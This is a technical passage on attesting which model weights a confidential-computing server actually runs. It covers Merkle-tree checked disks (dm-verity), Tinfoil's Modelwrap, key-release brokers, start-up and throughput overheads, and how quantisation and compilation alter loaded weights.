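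The measured program can also stop a model from running if its hash is not the expected one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that runs a safety benchmark inside a TEE and publishes a signed statement tying the model's hash to its score. When the developer later loads a model to serve the public, the TEE hashes it and aborts if the hash differs from the one in the statement. Users can then know that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

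The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) in Linux is a general form of this method that moves the hashing from the serving program into the kernel. IMA hashes files as programs access them and gives each file a log entry with its path and digest. It also extends a register with every entry, so the verifier can replay the log, as it does for the start-up stages, and then check each entry. The verifier might require a particular hash for each weight file and reject a software library with a known flaw.

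This requires no changes to the serving program, and the same log can show which programs ran. But IMA hashes only the files that its policy selects, and a policy written to record programs and libraries may leave out the weights. IMA also hashes a file when a program opens it. If the file is too big to stay in memory, the kernel may later reread parts of it from disk without hashing them, so the program could use weights that differ from the ones IMA hashed.

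### A disk that checks every block

A hash-checked disk closes that gap by checking data every time the kernel reads it. Checking one small piece of a 140-gigabyte file against an ordinary hash would mean rehashing the whole file, so the disk uses a Merkle tree. The tree divides the data into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes groups of those digests until a single root hash remains. Changing any block changes the root hash.

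For example, four blocks with the digests 12, 30, 5 and 20 can be combined in pairs using the earlier toy rule, (7 × left + right) mod 97. The first pair gives 17 and the second gives 55. For these two results, 7 × 17 + 55 is 174, which leaves a remainder of 77 when divided by 97, so the root hash is 77.

To check only the third block, a verifier hashes it, which gives 5, and also needs the neighbouring digest, 20, and the first pair's result, 17. The verifier then computes 7 × 5 + 20 = 55 and 7 × 17 + 55 = 174, which again leaves 77. If the host had substituted a block with digest 6, the result would have been 84. Only the root hash needs protection. The host can store the digests 20 and 17 on the same untrusted disk as the data, because false values would also lead to the wrong root.

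Real trees join more than two branches at a time. Modelwrap, Tinfoil's tool for packaging weights, uses SHA-256 and blocks of 4,096 bytes. Each digest takes 32 bytes, so 128 fit in a block, and each block of digests joins 128 branches. For 140 gigabytes of weights, there would be about 34.2 million data blocks. The four levels of digests above them would have 267,029 blocks, then 2,087, then 17, then one. The root hash is the hash of that single top block. Checking a data block from scratch therefore takes five hashes.

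The Linux component dm-verity does the checking. It sits between the disk and the programs that read from it. When a server reads part of a weight file, dm-verity fetches the block, hashes it, and follows the tree up to the root hash it received when the disk was set up. It returns the data if the values match and a read error if they don't. The server needs no modification. Android phones have used the same mechanism to protect their system software since 2013.

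dm-verity checks each read, so it detects tampering by the host even after the server has started. The disk has to be read-only, since any legitimate change would also break the hash tree, but this is not a problem for a server that only reads its weights.

### From a Hugging Face commit to a quote

The following description of Modelwrap's chain comes mostly from the documentation of Tinfoil, its vendor, but the code is open source and an outsider can repeat the packaging.

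1. The user names a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish weights, and gives a commit, which identifies one exact version of the files. Modelwrap downloads that version and checks it against the site's checksums.
2. Modelwrap packs the files into a read-only disk image. It does this with fixed versions of the packing tools, under a numbered set of rules for the layout, so that Tinfoil and anyone else who starts from the same commit get identical bytes.
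3. It builds the Merkle tree and outputs the root hash.
4. The root hash goes into a configuration file, which also fixes the container images, the version of the virtual machine and the command that starts the server. Tinfoil keeps this file in a public repository.
5. An automated job works out what measurements a machine with that configuration should produce. It signs them and records them in the transparency log of Sigstore, a public signing service. Nobody can remove entries from that log unnoticed.
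6. The SHA-256 hash of the configuration file goes on the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers.
7. When the virtual machine starts, measured software checks the configuration file on disk against the hash on the command line. It then sets up the weight disk with the root hash from the file. It also checks the GPU's attestation and abandons the start-up if that fails.
8. The serving program loads the model, and dm-verity checks each block as it does so.
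9. The customer's software checks the quote's signature and compares its measurements with the signed ones from step 5.

(The company's blog post puts the root hash itself on the command line, while Tinfoil puts the configuration file in between in its documentation. The longer chain has one more hash to check and is otherwise equivalent.)

The usual set-up program for dm-verity reads its settings, such as the size of the data, from a header on the disk, which the host can edit. Newer versions of Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) therefore ignore the header and take every setting from fixed values or from information that the quote covers.

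A host that wants to substitute a cheaper model now has few options. If it alters the weight disk, the server gets read errors. If it writes a different root hash into the configuration file, the file no longer matches the command line. If it changes the command line as well, the launch measurement changes and the customer's check fails.

Tinfoil could still publish a new release whose configuration names the cheaper model. The automatic checks would all pass, because the customer's software compares the quote with measurements that Tinfoil published. The change would be visible to anyone who checked the public log. To verify which model is running, a customer, or someone acting for many customers, has to read the configuration, rebuild the package from the Hugging Face commit and compare root hashes. Without that step, the customer can confirm that Tinfoil is running what it published, but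 not which model that is.

In Tinfoil's hosted service, the customer's software checks a router that runs in its own TEE, and the router checks the machine that holds the model. The router's measured code fixes the repository for each model but accepts the latest release from that repository. The router can list each model's release and expected measurement, so a customer who has verified the router can use the list to find the right configuration. The customer may not be able to check the model's machine directly, because that machine restricts incoming connections.

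COCOON's documentation describes a similar design. A build script downloads a model from Hugging Face, packs it into an archive with sorted files and standardised timestamps, and computes a dm-verity hash. A server then advertises the model's name with that hash.

### The argument, premise by premise

With a hash-checked disk, a customer relies on five premises when concluding from a quote that a particular model is answering. Let R be the disk's root hash.

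1. A genuine processor signed the quote, and nobody has extracted its signing key.
2. The virtual machine started with the expected firmware, kernel and configuration, and that configuration contains R.
3. The kernel checks every block that it reads from the weight disk against R.
4. The server loads its model from that disk and answers prompts with what it loaded.
5. The GPU holds and runs what the server sent to it.

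If all five are true, the replies come from the weights whose root hash is R.

Premise 1 depends on a signature and on the manufacturer's care with its hardware and keys. Premise 2 depends almost entirely on hashes, because a different kernel or command line would change the launch measurement, and a different configuration file would fail the comparison during start-up. Measured software checks the configuration file, but that software is small and open to inspection.

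Premise 3 depends on both hashes and software. The hashing is about as strong as anything in the argument, because nobody knows how to make a false block that passes the SHA-256 check. But the kernel must keep performing that check for as long as the machine runs. An attacker who exploited a bug to take control of the kernel after start-up could switch the check off without changing the launch measurement.

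Premise 4 is the weakest for many systems, because it rests on trusted software alone. A hash can show which serving program is running, but not whether that program will download a second model over the network and use that instead, or apply an adapter (a small additional set of weights that changes the model's behaviour) from outside the verified disk. Duddu and He include the adapter in their digest for this reason. Somebody has to read the program's code to exclude these possibilities. The configuration file helps a little, since it fixes the start command and therefore the directory the server is told to load from. Many servers also convert the weights after loading them, so premise 4 is often only approximately true.

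For premise 5, authentication tags protect the weights on their way to the GPU. After that, the customer must trust NVIDIA's firmware and the closed-source CUDA software, because nothing hashes the weights in GPU memory.

If a customer's root hash matches the one in the attestation report and the quote is valid, the machine can't read different weights from that disk while the kernel works as intended. Tinfoil goes slightly too far in writing that the customer then knows that the enclave is running exactly those weights, because that also depends on premises 4 and 5. Those premises are reasonable for a widely read open-source server on a confidential GPU, but much harder to defend for a closed server that the operator wrote.

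The argument is nearly the same for the first two methods. If the weights are in the measured image, the processor maker's launch code replaces the kernel in premise 3. If the server hashes the weights at loading, the server's hashing code replaces the kernel, and the customer must trust that code to hash the same bytes that it uses. Both methods still depend on premises 4 and 5.

### Releasing a key only to approved software

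The fourth method began as protection for secret weights. The developer encrypts them, and a service called a key broker gives the decryption key only to a machine whose quote it approves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contains a reference design. Pattern Labs is an AI security company and Anthropic develops the Claude models, so one of the two has secret weights of its own to protect. Their procedure has these steps:

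1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores them, possibly on a disk that the host controls. The key stays with the key service.
2. The approved program starts in a TEE and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It requests a quote that contains the public key.
3. It sends the quote to the key service over an encrypted connection.
4. The service checks the quote. If the measurements are on its approved list, it encrypts the weight key with the program's public key and sends it back.
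5. The program recovers the weight key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

Step 4 protects against an impostor who forwards somebody else's valid quote to the service. The impostor would receive an encrypted key that only the TEE described in that quote can decrypt.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the company's own reference design, in which a broker passes the evidence to an attestation service. That service gets its reference values from a third service and may send the GPU's report to NVIDIA or Intel for checking. The broker releases the key only if the result is satisfactory. NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the things the design doesn't protect against.

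Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key service. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights, and the provider could probably do so too. A service on the developer's own machine avoids that, but requires an outside network connection and some difficult engineering, including code that validates quotes correctly. The service can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. The paper notes that a RAND report on protecting weights effectively requires this last arrangement for models whose theft would be most dangerous.

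The paper also recommends that the program that receives the key be a general loader containing no secrets, so that the developer, the host and the customer can all inspect its source. Its build should be reproducible, because a party that controls the build could add code that leaks the weights or the prompts. The developer should log every use of the key. Retired programs with known flaws should be removed from the approved list, because an attacker could otherwise start an old version, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw.

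This protects the developer well, but it proves less to the customer than it may seem to. The broker's rule ensures that the secret weights run only on machines with approved software. It doesn't ensure that a machine with approved software is running those weights, which is what the customer wants to know. A general loader can serve many models, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic themselves point out, so two machines with the same launch measurement could be running different ones. A hosting company could let the approved program obtain the key and then have it serve a cheaper model whose weights need no key.

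To get the second statement, the measured program must serve only weights that it has decrypted with the released key and checked against a hash. Encryption alone isn't enough, because some common kinds of disk encryption don't detect altered data. For its encrypted version, Modelwrap encrypts the disk image and uses dm-verity to check the decrypted data. It also derives each disk's key partly from the root hash, so each package has its own key.

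Even without such a program, an auditor can use the broker's log to see that a machine with approved software obtained the key to a particular model at a particular time. The auditor still has to trust whoever keeps the log, and can't tell from it whether the machine went on to use the model.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest as a common format for such release rules. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explained it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* in September 2026. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the measurements a server must match and the hardware evidence it must provide to receive the key. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. It can also link to a separate model-signing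 standard to connect the weights to their publisher.

The broker issues a single-use challenge and checks the CPU's evidence and, where the manifest requires it, the GPU's. It then encrypts the key for the server that supplied the evidence. The server must renew its permission at set intervals or stop serving and erase the key. The broker must already know which manifest to apply, since otherwise an attacker could submit a permissive manifest, signed with their own keys, along with the request.

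Siddique demonstrated the rule with a small program that released the key to a request with an approved measurement and withheld it from a request with a different one. The demonstration used invented evidence and a placeholder key, and did not involve a model.

The public test suite has similar limits. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* reports that all 91 checks pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The quickstart example runs the broker and the server in one ordinary Python process. Passing the tests therefore shows that the reference code applies its rules correctly to made-up inputs. To find out whether it works on real hardware, developers have to test it on the machines they plan to use. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers.

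Siddique also acknowledges that an approved measurement doesn't make software safe. If the approved server has a function that exports the weights or lets the operator switch models, it will still have that function after the broker has checked its quote, so somebody has to read the code, as with the other methods.

### The methods side by side

The last column of the table applies only if the verifier can already check the quote and knows what the measured software does. If the weights are secret, most verifiers can only tell whether the hash has changed. File signing doesn't involve a quote, but the table includes it for comparison.

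| Method | What is hashed | When | By what | Who can check the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the measured image | The whole image, including the weights | At launch, before the virtual machine runs | TDX module or AMD firmware | Anyone who can rebuild the image |
| Hash at loading | The weights that the server loads | Once, usually at start-up | The measured serving program | Anyone with the weight files or a trusted commitment |
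| IMA | Each file that the policy selects | When a program opens the file | The measured kernel | Anyone with reference hashes for the files |
| Hash-checked disk | Every block of the packaged weights | Once at packaging, then at each read from disk | The packaging tool, then dm-verity in the measured kernel | Anyone who can rebuild the package and compare root hashes |
| Key release | The software that requests the key; the weights only if that software also checks them | Before the key is released | The hardware and start-up software; the key broker compares the result | The key's owner; customers only if the software refuses all other weights |
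| Signed model files | The published files | At signing, and again at download | The publisher, then the downloader | Whoever holds the files and the publisher's public key |

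## The time and storage that checking hundreds of gigabytes takes

On a well-configured server, checking a model of more than 500 gigabytes adds a minute or two to a start-up that already takes several minutes, and adds no time once the model is answering prompts. Size alone therefore does not make weight attestation infeasible. The added time becomes a serious problem when servers restart often, or when software hashes the weights slowly or rehashes them for every answer.

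Attestation overhead comes from four steps that behave differently, so a single figure would mix them together. Someone has to build the weight commitment once for each version of the model. The server has to check the weights each time it starts, and it has to send them to the GPU over the encrypted path. The hardware also has to produce a quote.

Obtaining the quote takes the least time of these steps. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds to obtain a TDX quote and a report from one H100. Model size doesn't affect this time, because the quote holds only a digest. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up.

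### Building the commitment once

Since 128 digests fit in one block of a dm-verity hash tree, the lowest level of digests takes up 1/128 as much space as the weights. The next level takes up 1/128 of that, and so on:

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127, or about 0.79%

Tinfoil packaged three models with Modelwrap and measured an overhead of about 0.8%, as the formula predicts. The largest, Kimi K2, is 554 gigabytes, or about 135.3 million blocks. The four tree levels above those blocks contain 1,056,672, 8,256, 65 and 1 blocks, which total about 4.4 gigabytes. Four levels are enough for any model up to 1.1 terabytes, and a fifth would raise the limit to about 140 terabytes.

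| Model | Package | Hash tree, by the formula | Build time | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 4.3 MB | 5 s | 0.11 GB/s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 1.4 GB | 4 min 5 s | 0.75 GB/s |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 4.4 GB | 13 min 25 s | 0.69 GB/s |

Most of the build time is spent writing the disk image and computing hashes. A customer who wants to confirm the root hash independently has to download the model and then repeat this work. Downloading 554 gigabytes at one gigabit per second takes 74 minutes, so the download is likely to be the bigger inconvenience.

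The package for GPT-OSS-120B is about three times the size of the weights that a server loads from it, probably because the repository holds the same weights in several formats. The extra copies take up disk space but don't slow start-up, because dm-verity checks only the blocks that the server reads.

### Checking at each start

Tinfoil also timed cold reads, in which every block comes from the disk rather than from a copy in memory. On a fast NVMe drive (solid-state storage connected over PCIe), reading all the model files took about 80% longer with dm-verity than without it.

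A server that reads a file in order needs far fewer than the five hashes per block that a check from scratch requires. Each group of 128 neighbouring blocks shares one block of digests, and the kernel checks that block once and caches the result. Reading the whole of Kimi K2 therefore means hashing only about 0.8% more data than the model contains.

Newer kernels should reduce the 80% overhead. A Linux patch (Biggers, 2025, *dm-verity*) makes the kernel hash two blocks at once. Biggers reports roughly 35% more throughput on cold reads but warns that the figure "jumps around a lot". If Tinfoil's server gained as much, its checked cold reads would take about a third longer than unchecked ones. The gain depends on the processor. For the change that supplies the faster hash function, Biggers (*lib/crypto*) lists a 38% improvement on two recent generations of Intel server chips and 98% on an AMD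 Zen 4 server chip. The AMD gain is larger because AMD's chips can run more of the relevant instructions in parallel.

The percentage also depends on the drive. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) used a slow cloud disk, limited to about 131 megabytes per second, and an ordinary SHA-256 hash instead of dm-verity. Downloading 140 gigabytes took 2,220 seconds. Hashing the data as it arrived changed that by less than 0.1%, because the processor could hash far faster than the data came in. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards brought the total to 3,407 seconds, 53% more, because the machine had only 32 gigabytes of memory and had to read the file from disk again. With a 14-gigabyte file, the separate pass added only 7%.

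A server should therefore hash its weights in the same pass that loads them, which is also safer if the host is hostile. (Kliukovkin assumes that the machine's owner is honest, so these results are evidence about cost only.)

On a fast drive, an ordinary hash is the bottleneck. Chantasantitam and colleagues took 27.17 seconds to hash a 15-gigabyte Llama model, a rate of 0.55 gigabytes per second, and hashed their two smaller models at about 0.5. At the Llama rate, 554 gigabytes would take 17 minutes. Extra processor cores don't speed up a single hash, because each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) also reports slow hashing, with GPT2-XL, a model with only 1.6 billion parameters, taking up to 26 seconds.

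Hashing pieces separately and then hashing the list of digests lets a program spread the work across cores. Large models usually come as dozens of files, so each core can take its own file. Sixteen cores, each hashing 0.55 gigabytes per second, would finish Kimi K2 in about 63 seconds if the work divided perfectly. A hash tree allows more parallel work because each block can be hashed independently.

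Some constructions that allow this freedom are much too slow for small blocks. The order-independent product that Chantasantitam and colleagues use for training data takes 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, mostly for arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers. Processing 135 million blocks this way would take three and a half to four days of processor time. With 16-megabyte blocks, the same arithmetic would take 80 or 90 seconds, plus the time to hash the data.

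### Moving the weights to the GPU

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured how fast data moves from a virtual machine to a B300, an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. Confidential mode, which encrypts the transfer, reduced the speed from 55.5 gigabytes per second to 11.3 for a program using one CUDA context, which is roughly a program's working session on the GPU. Several processes, each with its own context, together reached 34.2 gigabytes per second in confidential mode.

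Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes per second on a B200, although elsewhere they give 3.5 without explaining the difference. Adding threads didn't help, and sixteen threads cut the rate to 5.4. They conclude that the only way to go faster is to use more GPUs. But they tested threads within a single context, where Yin and Wang found no gain either, so this doesn't rule out the improvement Yin and Wang got from several contexts.

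The papers also give different figures for the fixed delay each copy adds. Yin and Wang infer about 330 microseconds, while Asad and Grunseid measured 3 to 6 microseconds for small transfers. The difference hardly matters for loading weights if the software copies large blocks. Loading Kimi K2 in 64-megabyte blocks takes about 8,700 copies, so even the longer delay adds less than three seconds in total.

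The software that loads the model can waste far more time than the encryption does. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights come to 59 GiB (about 63 gigabytes), into a confidential B300 in several ways:

| Loader | Time |
|---|---|
| Default loader in vLLM, a common serving program | 287.1 s |
| The same, with eight threads | 56.8 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36.3 s |
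| With a pool of eight reusable contexts added | 20.0 s |
| With the contexts also created in advance and closed afterwards | 8.4 s |

Creating and closing eight secure contexts takes about nine seconds, so the best version moves that work out of the loading time. An earlier attempt that opened a new context for each file took 254 seconds, only slightly faster than the default.

The 287-second and 8.4-second loads both ran in confidential mode, so Yin and Wang's abstract is misleading when it calls the difference a 34-fold slowdown in loading. Even at the single-context rate, 63 gigabytes should cross the encrypted path in under six seconds, so most of the 287 seconds must come from how the default loader prepares and copies the data.

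Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential hosting, and they ran most of the B300 tests only once before returning the machine. But a difference this large is unlikely to be noise, and an RTX Pro 6000 gave almost the same times, 287.4 and 8.8 seconds. The paper's smaller differences deserve more caution.

The fast loader moves about 7.6 gigabytes per second, around fourteen times as fast as Chantasantitam and colleagues hashed their weights. An operator who switched to it but still hashed the weights in a single stream would wait nearly two minutes for the hash.

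### Starting a 554-gigabyte model

From these measurements, we can estimate the time for one start-up of Kimi K2 on a hypothetical server with eight B300s and a drive that reads 5 gigabytes per second. We assume that the server loads the GPUs one after another through a single context, and that the disk check adds Tinfoil's 80%. For the rest of the start-up, *Cloudburst*, a blog post about the serving program SGLang, reports 57 seconds of work such as importing code, tuning and warming up. We also assume that no two stages overlap, which makes both totals pessimistic.

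| Stage | Ordinary server | Confidential server that checks its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights from disk | 111 s | 199 s |
| Copy them to the GPUs | 10 s | 49 s |
| Obtain the quote and GPU reports | none | 2 s |
| Other start-up work | 57 s | 57 s |
| Total | 178 s | 307 s |

The confidential server takes about five minutes instead of three. Checking the weights accounts for 88 of the 129 extra seconds, the encrypted path for 39, and the quote for two. The table does not include the time to boot the virtual machine, which Asad and Grunseid also did not measure.

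Better software narrows the gap. With Biggers's 35% improvement and all eight GPUs loading at once, the confidential server's total start-up time falls to about 213 seconds, compared with 169 for an ordinary server that also loads its GPUs together. The gap would be much wider if the confidential server computed a single ordinary SHA-256 hash over all the weights at 0.55 gigabytes per second, because start-up would then take more than 18 minutes, even with the disk reads and hashing overlapping.

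### The cost while the model is serving

Once the weights are in GPU memory, the server no longer reads them from disk, so dm-verity has no blocks to check. A confidential server still loses some throughput (the number of tokens it produces per second) because it encrypts traffic to and from the GPU and between GPUs, but this loss is the same whether or not the weights were hashed.

| Measured by | GPU | Throughput lost |
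|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% when tuned, 30–40% with stock software |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 1–28%, depending on the model and the load |

NVIDIA advertises confidential-mode performance of "up to 98%" of normal, but its results for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model range from 92.5% to 99%. The company tested software that already included its own fixes. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, found that without such fixes, confidential mode reduced the throughput of stock SGLang by 34 to 39% on a small model. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the copy makes the program wait and leaves the GPU idle. Moving the copy to a separate thread, along with some other patches, reduced the loss to under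 1% in most of their tests on a single GPU.

Yin and Wang found the same problem with vLLM. Turning off the overlapping, which takes one setting, raised throughput on a 27-billion-parameter model from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 on an ordinary server. The high figures in the table therefore mostly come from serving software that nobody has adapted yet. A tuned server will probably lose a few percent, though it can still lose over 10% on several GPUs under a heavy load of long prompts and short answers, because encrypted traffic between the GPUs then takes up more of the time.

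### When the checking cost returns

The extra 129 seconds in the example is negligible for a server that runs for a month, but it is 3.6% of an hour-long run and more than a fifth of a ten-minute run.

Short runs are common where an operator uses autoscaling, which adds servers as demand rises and removes them as it falls. Kliukovkin found that adding a server for a 140-gigabyte model took 40.7 minutes if the server had to download the files again, but 11.7 seconds if it already held a copy. The 11.7 seconds doesn't include loading the weights, because the test used random data in place of real weights and served a tiny model.

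A confidential server can also use a copy on the host's disk, but each new virtual machine has to check the blocks again. At the speeds in the example, reading and checking 140 gigabytes would take about 50 seconds, compared with 28 seconds without the check. The check would noticeably delay a customer waiting for a new server, but the delay is small compared with the download time.

Restarting only the serving program takes less time than rebooting the virtual machine, because the kernel keeps recently read blocks in protected memory and doesn't check them again while they stay there. The operator has to give the virtual machine enough memory to hold the model, which for Kimi K2 means over half a terabyte.

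Failover, in which a second server takes over from one that has broken down, raises the same problem with less warning. An operator who can't accept a five-minute gap can keep a spare server running with its weights already checked and loaded. The operator then pays for idle GPUs, but an operator without attestation would also need a spare to avoid a three-minute gap.

Frequent changes to the weights are harder to handle because a dm-verity disk is read-only. A new version of Kimi K2 requires another 13-minute build, a new root hash and a restart, even if only one layer has changed. If the change is a small adapter, the operator could put it on a second disk with its own root hash. A small disk should build quickly, since Tinfoil's 549-megabyte package took five seconds.

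Gan and Ghodsi also describe using a separate digest for each layer. They support lattice hashing, which adds the digests of the pieces together, so a program can subtract a changed layer's old digest and add the new one without rehashing the other layers. This would suit a laboratory that releases a new fine-tuned version every day, but the measured software would have to check the digests itself instead of relying on dm-verity.

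Model size matters most clearly when a machine hashes the weights again for every answer. When Chantasantitam and colleagues did this for a single prompt to the 15-gigabyte Llama model, the time rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. The wait roughly tripled; the 66% overhead they report is a share of the longer time. Hashing the model once for a session of 50 prompts raised the total from 227 to 256 seconds, or 13%. With the same code, hashing a 554-gigabyte model for every answer would delay each one by 17 minutes. Duddu and He's method avoids that delay by hashing the weights only at start-up.

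A customer might want the server to hash the weights in GPU memory from time to time, in case they have changed since loading. Copying Kimi K2's weights back to the CPU would take about 46 seconds at the 12.1 gigabytes per second that Yin and Wang measured for GPU-to-CPU transfers, and would take bandwidth from the server's normal traffic. Hashing on the GPU avoids the copy. Gan and Ghodsi built software that does this with Merkle trees and lattice hashes, and report that it runs up to 269 times as fast as a CPU-based baseline. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes combining GPU hashing with Intel TDX attestation.

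Reading the memory would be quick. Yin and Wang measured about 2,900 gigabytes per second within a confidential B300, so each of eight GPUs could read its 69 gigabytes in around 24 milliseconds. Hashing would take longer and would occupy the GPU while customers wait for answers, so the overall slowdown depends on how often the operator runs the check. In their threat model, Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machine doing the checking is secure. They also designed their software partly for systems that load weights straight into the GPU, bypassing the CPU. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks one such route, from the network card, so a confidential server can't yet get the full benefit of that design.

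## When the running weights differ from the published file

Checking a disk against a hash can show that a server read the exact published file. Most servers then join matrices, round numbers to fewer bits and rearrange them to suit a particular chip, so the bytes in GPU memory seldom match those on disk. Whether that matters depends on what the customer meant by asking for a particular model.

### Three meanings of "the same model"

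The strictest meaning of "the same weights" is identical file bytes, which is all that a weight commitment fixes. A looser meaning is identical tensor values. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a matrix, and its values are identical if every number is the same and in the same place in the same array, however the file stores it. The loosest meaning is equivalent behaviour, where two systems give the same answers to the same prompts, either exactly or so nearly that a reasonable test can't tell them apart.

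Saving a BF16 model in the ordinary 32-bit format changes its hash without changing any of its values. BF16 is the 16-bit format in which developers publish many large models. It stores the number 0.5 as two bytes, 3F 00, while the 32-bit format stores it as four, 3F 00 00 00.

Values can also differ while behaviour stays the same. A toy network with two hidden units might compute

y = 2 × max(0, 3x) + 5 × max(0, x)

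For x = 1, this gives 11. Doubling the 3 and halving the 2 gives 1 × max(0, 6x) + 5 × max(0, x), which is also 11 at x = 1. The two networks give the same output for every x, even though two of their four weights differ.

Conversely, two servers can load the same file, hold the same weights and still behave differently. One might always pick the most likely next word, while the other picks at random according to the model's probabilities.

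The biggest risk for the hosting company's customer is a server that reads the correct file, passes every dm-verity check, and then rounds each weight to 4 bits before running the model. The running weights then differ from the published ones even though the file matches, and the answers may be slightly worse. Tinfoil lists silent quantisation (rounding weights to fewer bits) as one of the concerns behind Modelwrap. Checking the root hash rules out a file that somebody quantised beforehand. To rule out quantisation after the file is read, the customer also has to check the start command in the measured configuration and know what the serving program does by default.

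### From the disk to the GPU

The mildest change is fusing. Nearly all language models compute three projections of their input, called queries, keys and values, and published files often store the weights for these as three matrices. Serving programs such as vLLM stack them into one, because a GPU handles one large multiplication faster than three small ones. The program renames the result but copies the numbers unchanged, so anyone with the file and the program's source can work out exactly what the fused matrix should contain.

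Changing the number format requires rounding, unless the new format can hold every value of the old one. A fixed rounding rule gives only one result for each number, so this step is reproducible too.

Quantisation rounds much more heavily. It stores each weight as a small whole number and keeps one scale for each group of weights. Suppose a group contains 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, and the whole numbers run from −7 to 7. The scale is the largest weight divided by 7, or 0.10. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and 0. When the GPU needs the weights, it multiplies these numbers by the scale and gets 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.

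This simple method should produce the same bits on any machine, because the largest number in a group doesn't depend on the order in which a processor compares them. But the weights 0.70, −0.28, 0.09 and 0.02 would produce the same four whole numbers, so a verifier who has only the quantised model can't recover the published one.

More elaborate quantization methods, such as AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model to see which weights matter most, then adjust the scales or the rounding accordingly. Their output depends on the sample and on long sums, whose results can vary slightly between GPUs. Two conversions may therefore differ in a few bits even if nobody tampered with either.

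Some GPU programs also need the weights in a particular order. Marlin, which vLLM uses for 4-bit models, is one example. Reordering is deterministic and changes no values, but the right order depends on the program and sometimes on the type of GPU, so one published file can have several correct layouts.

A compiler's output is harder to reproduce because many compilers include an autotuner, which times several ways of doing a calculation and keeps the fastest. TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for running models, packs the chosen GPU programs and usually the weights into one file, called an engine or plan. NVIDIA's *Precision Control* page explains that when two implementations take about the same time, system noise can determine which one is chosen. Separate builds therefore typically produce engines whose results aren't bit-identical. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds*, from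 the documentation for TensorRT 10, adds that the competing implementations may run at different precisions.

In the NVIDIA forum thread *Two TRT compiled engines that were generated from the same Onnx model*, a developer, orong13, compared two such engines and traced a difference in speed to a single layer. The reply was that building an engine isn't supposed to be deterministic, though one engine should always give the same output for the same input. Another forum answer, in *TensorRT Plan Building Deterministic*, confirms that plan files made at different times may differ.

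A developer can make TensorRT repeat its earlier choices by keeping an editable timing cache and the build logs, which list the implementation it selected for each layer. Anyone publishing a reference value for an engine should still build it twice this way and compare the files.

| Step | Effect on the weights | Same bits every time? |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming and fusing | None | Yes, for one version of the program |
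| Changing number format | Rounding, unless the new format holds every old value | Yes, under a fixed rounding rule |
| Simple quantisation at load | Heavy rounding | It should be |
| Quantisation with sample text | Heavy rounding and rescaling | Only with the same sample and software, and probably the same type of GPU |
| Reordering for a GPU program | None | Yes, for one program and type of GPU |
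| Compiling and autotuning | Often none, but the order of arithmetic changes | Not unless the developer fixes the choices |
| Building a TensorRT engine | Possible conversion and merging | Typically not |

The answers for the first five rows follow from the arithmetic, and anyone with two servers can test them by hashing the converted tensors on both. Where the answer is yes, a verifier can produce a reference value by converting the published file with the same software. No reference value exists in advance for a freshly built TensorRT engine.

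### Settings that a weight hash leaves out

Even with the right values in memory, a model can behave differently because of things outside its weights.

| Setting | What it changes | How a quote can cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | How text becomes numbers | Package it with the weights |
| Chat template | How the server marks who said what | Package it with the weights |
| Adapter | The effective weights | Give it its own hash and forbid loading others |
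| System prompt | Standing instructions the user may not see | Put it in the measured configuration |
| Sampling settings | How the server picks each word from the probabilities | Fix the defaults; sign the values used for each answer |
| Context limit | How much text the model can take into account | Fix it in the start command |
| Draft model | Which words a small model proposes for the large one to check | Hash it, and fix the rule for accepting its proposals |

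A draft model doesn't change the large model's output probabilities if the server uses an exact acceptance rule. A looser rule is faster but accepts some of the draft model's tokens that the exact rule would reject.

Modelwrap packages configuration files with the weights, so its root hash covers a tokenizer and chat template stored in the same repository. Some serving programs accept a replacement for either on the command line, which is another reason to read the start command. Tinfoil's measured configuration also fixes the container images, so the quote covers defaults written into the serving program.

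Customers often choose the sampling settings, so the start-up configuration can't fix them. The measured program can instead include them in a signed statement about each answer. Chantasantitam and colleagues define such a statement, but it has no entry for temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The verifier has to learn the temperature from the program's code.

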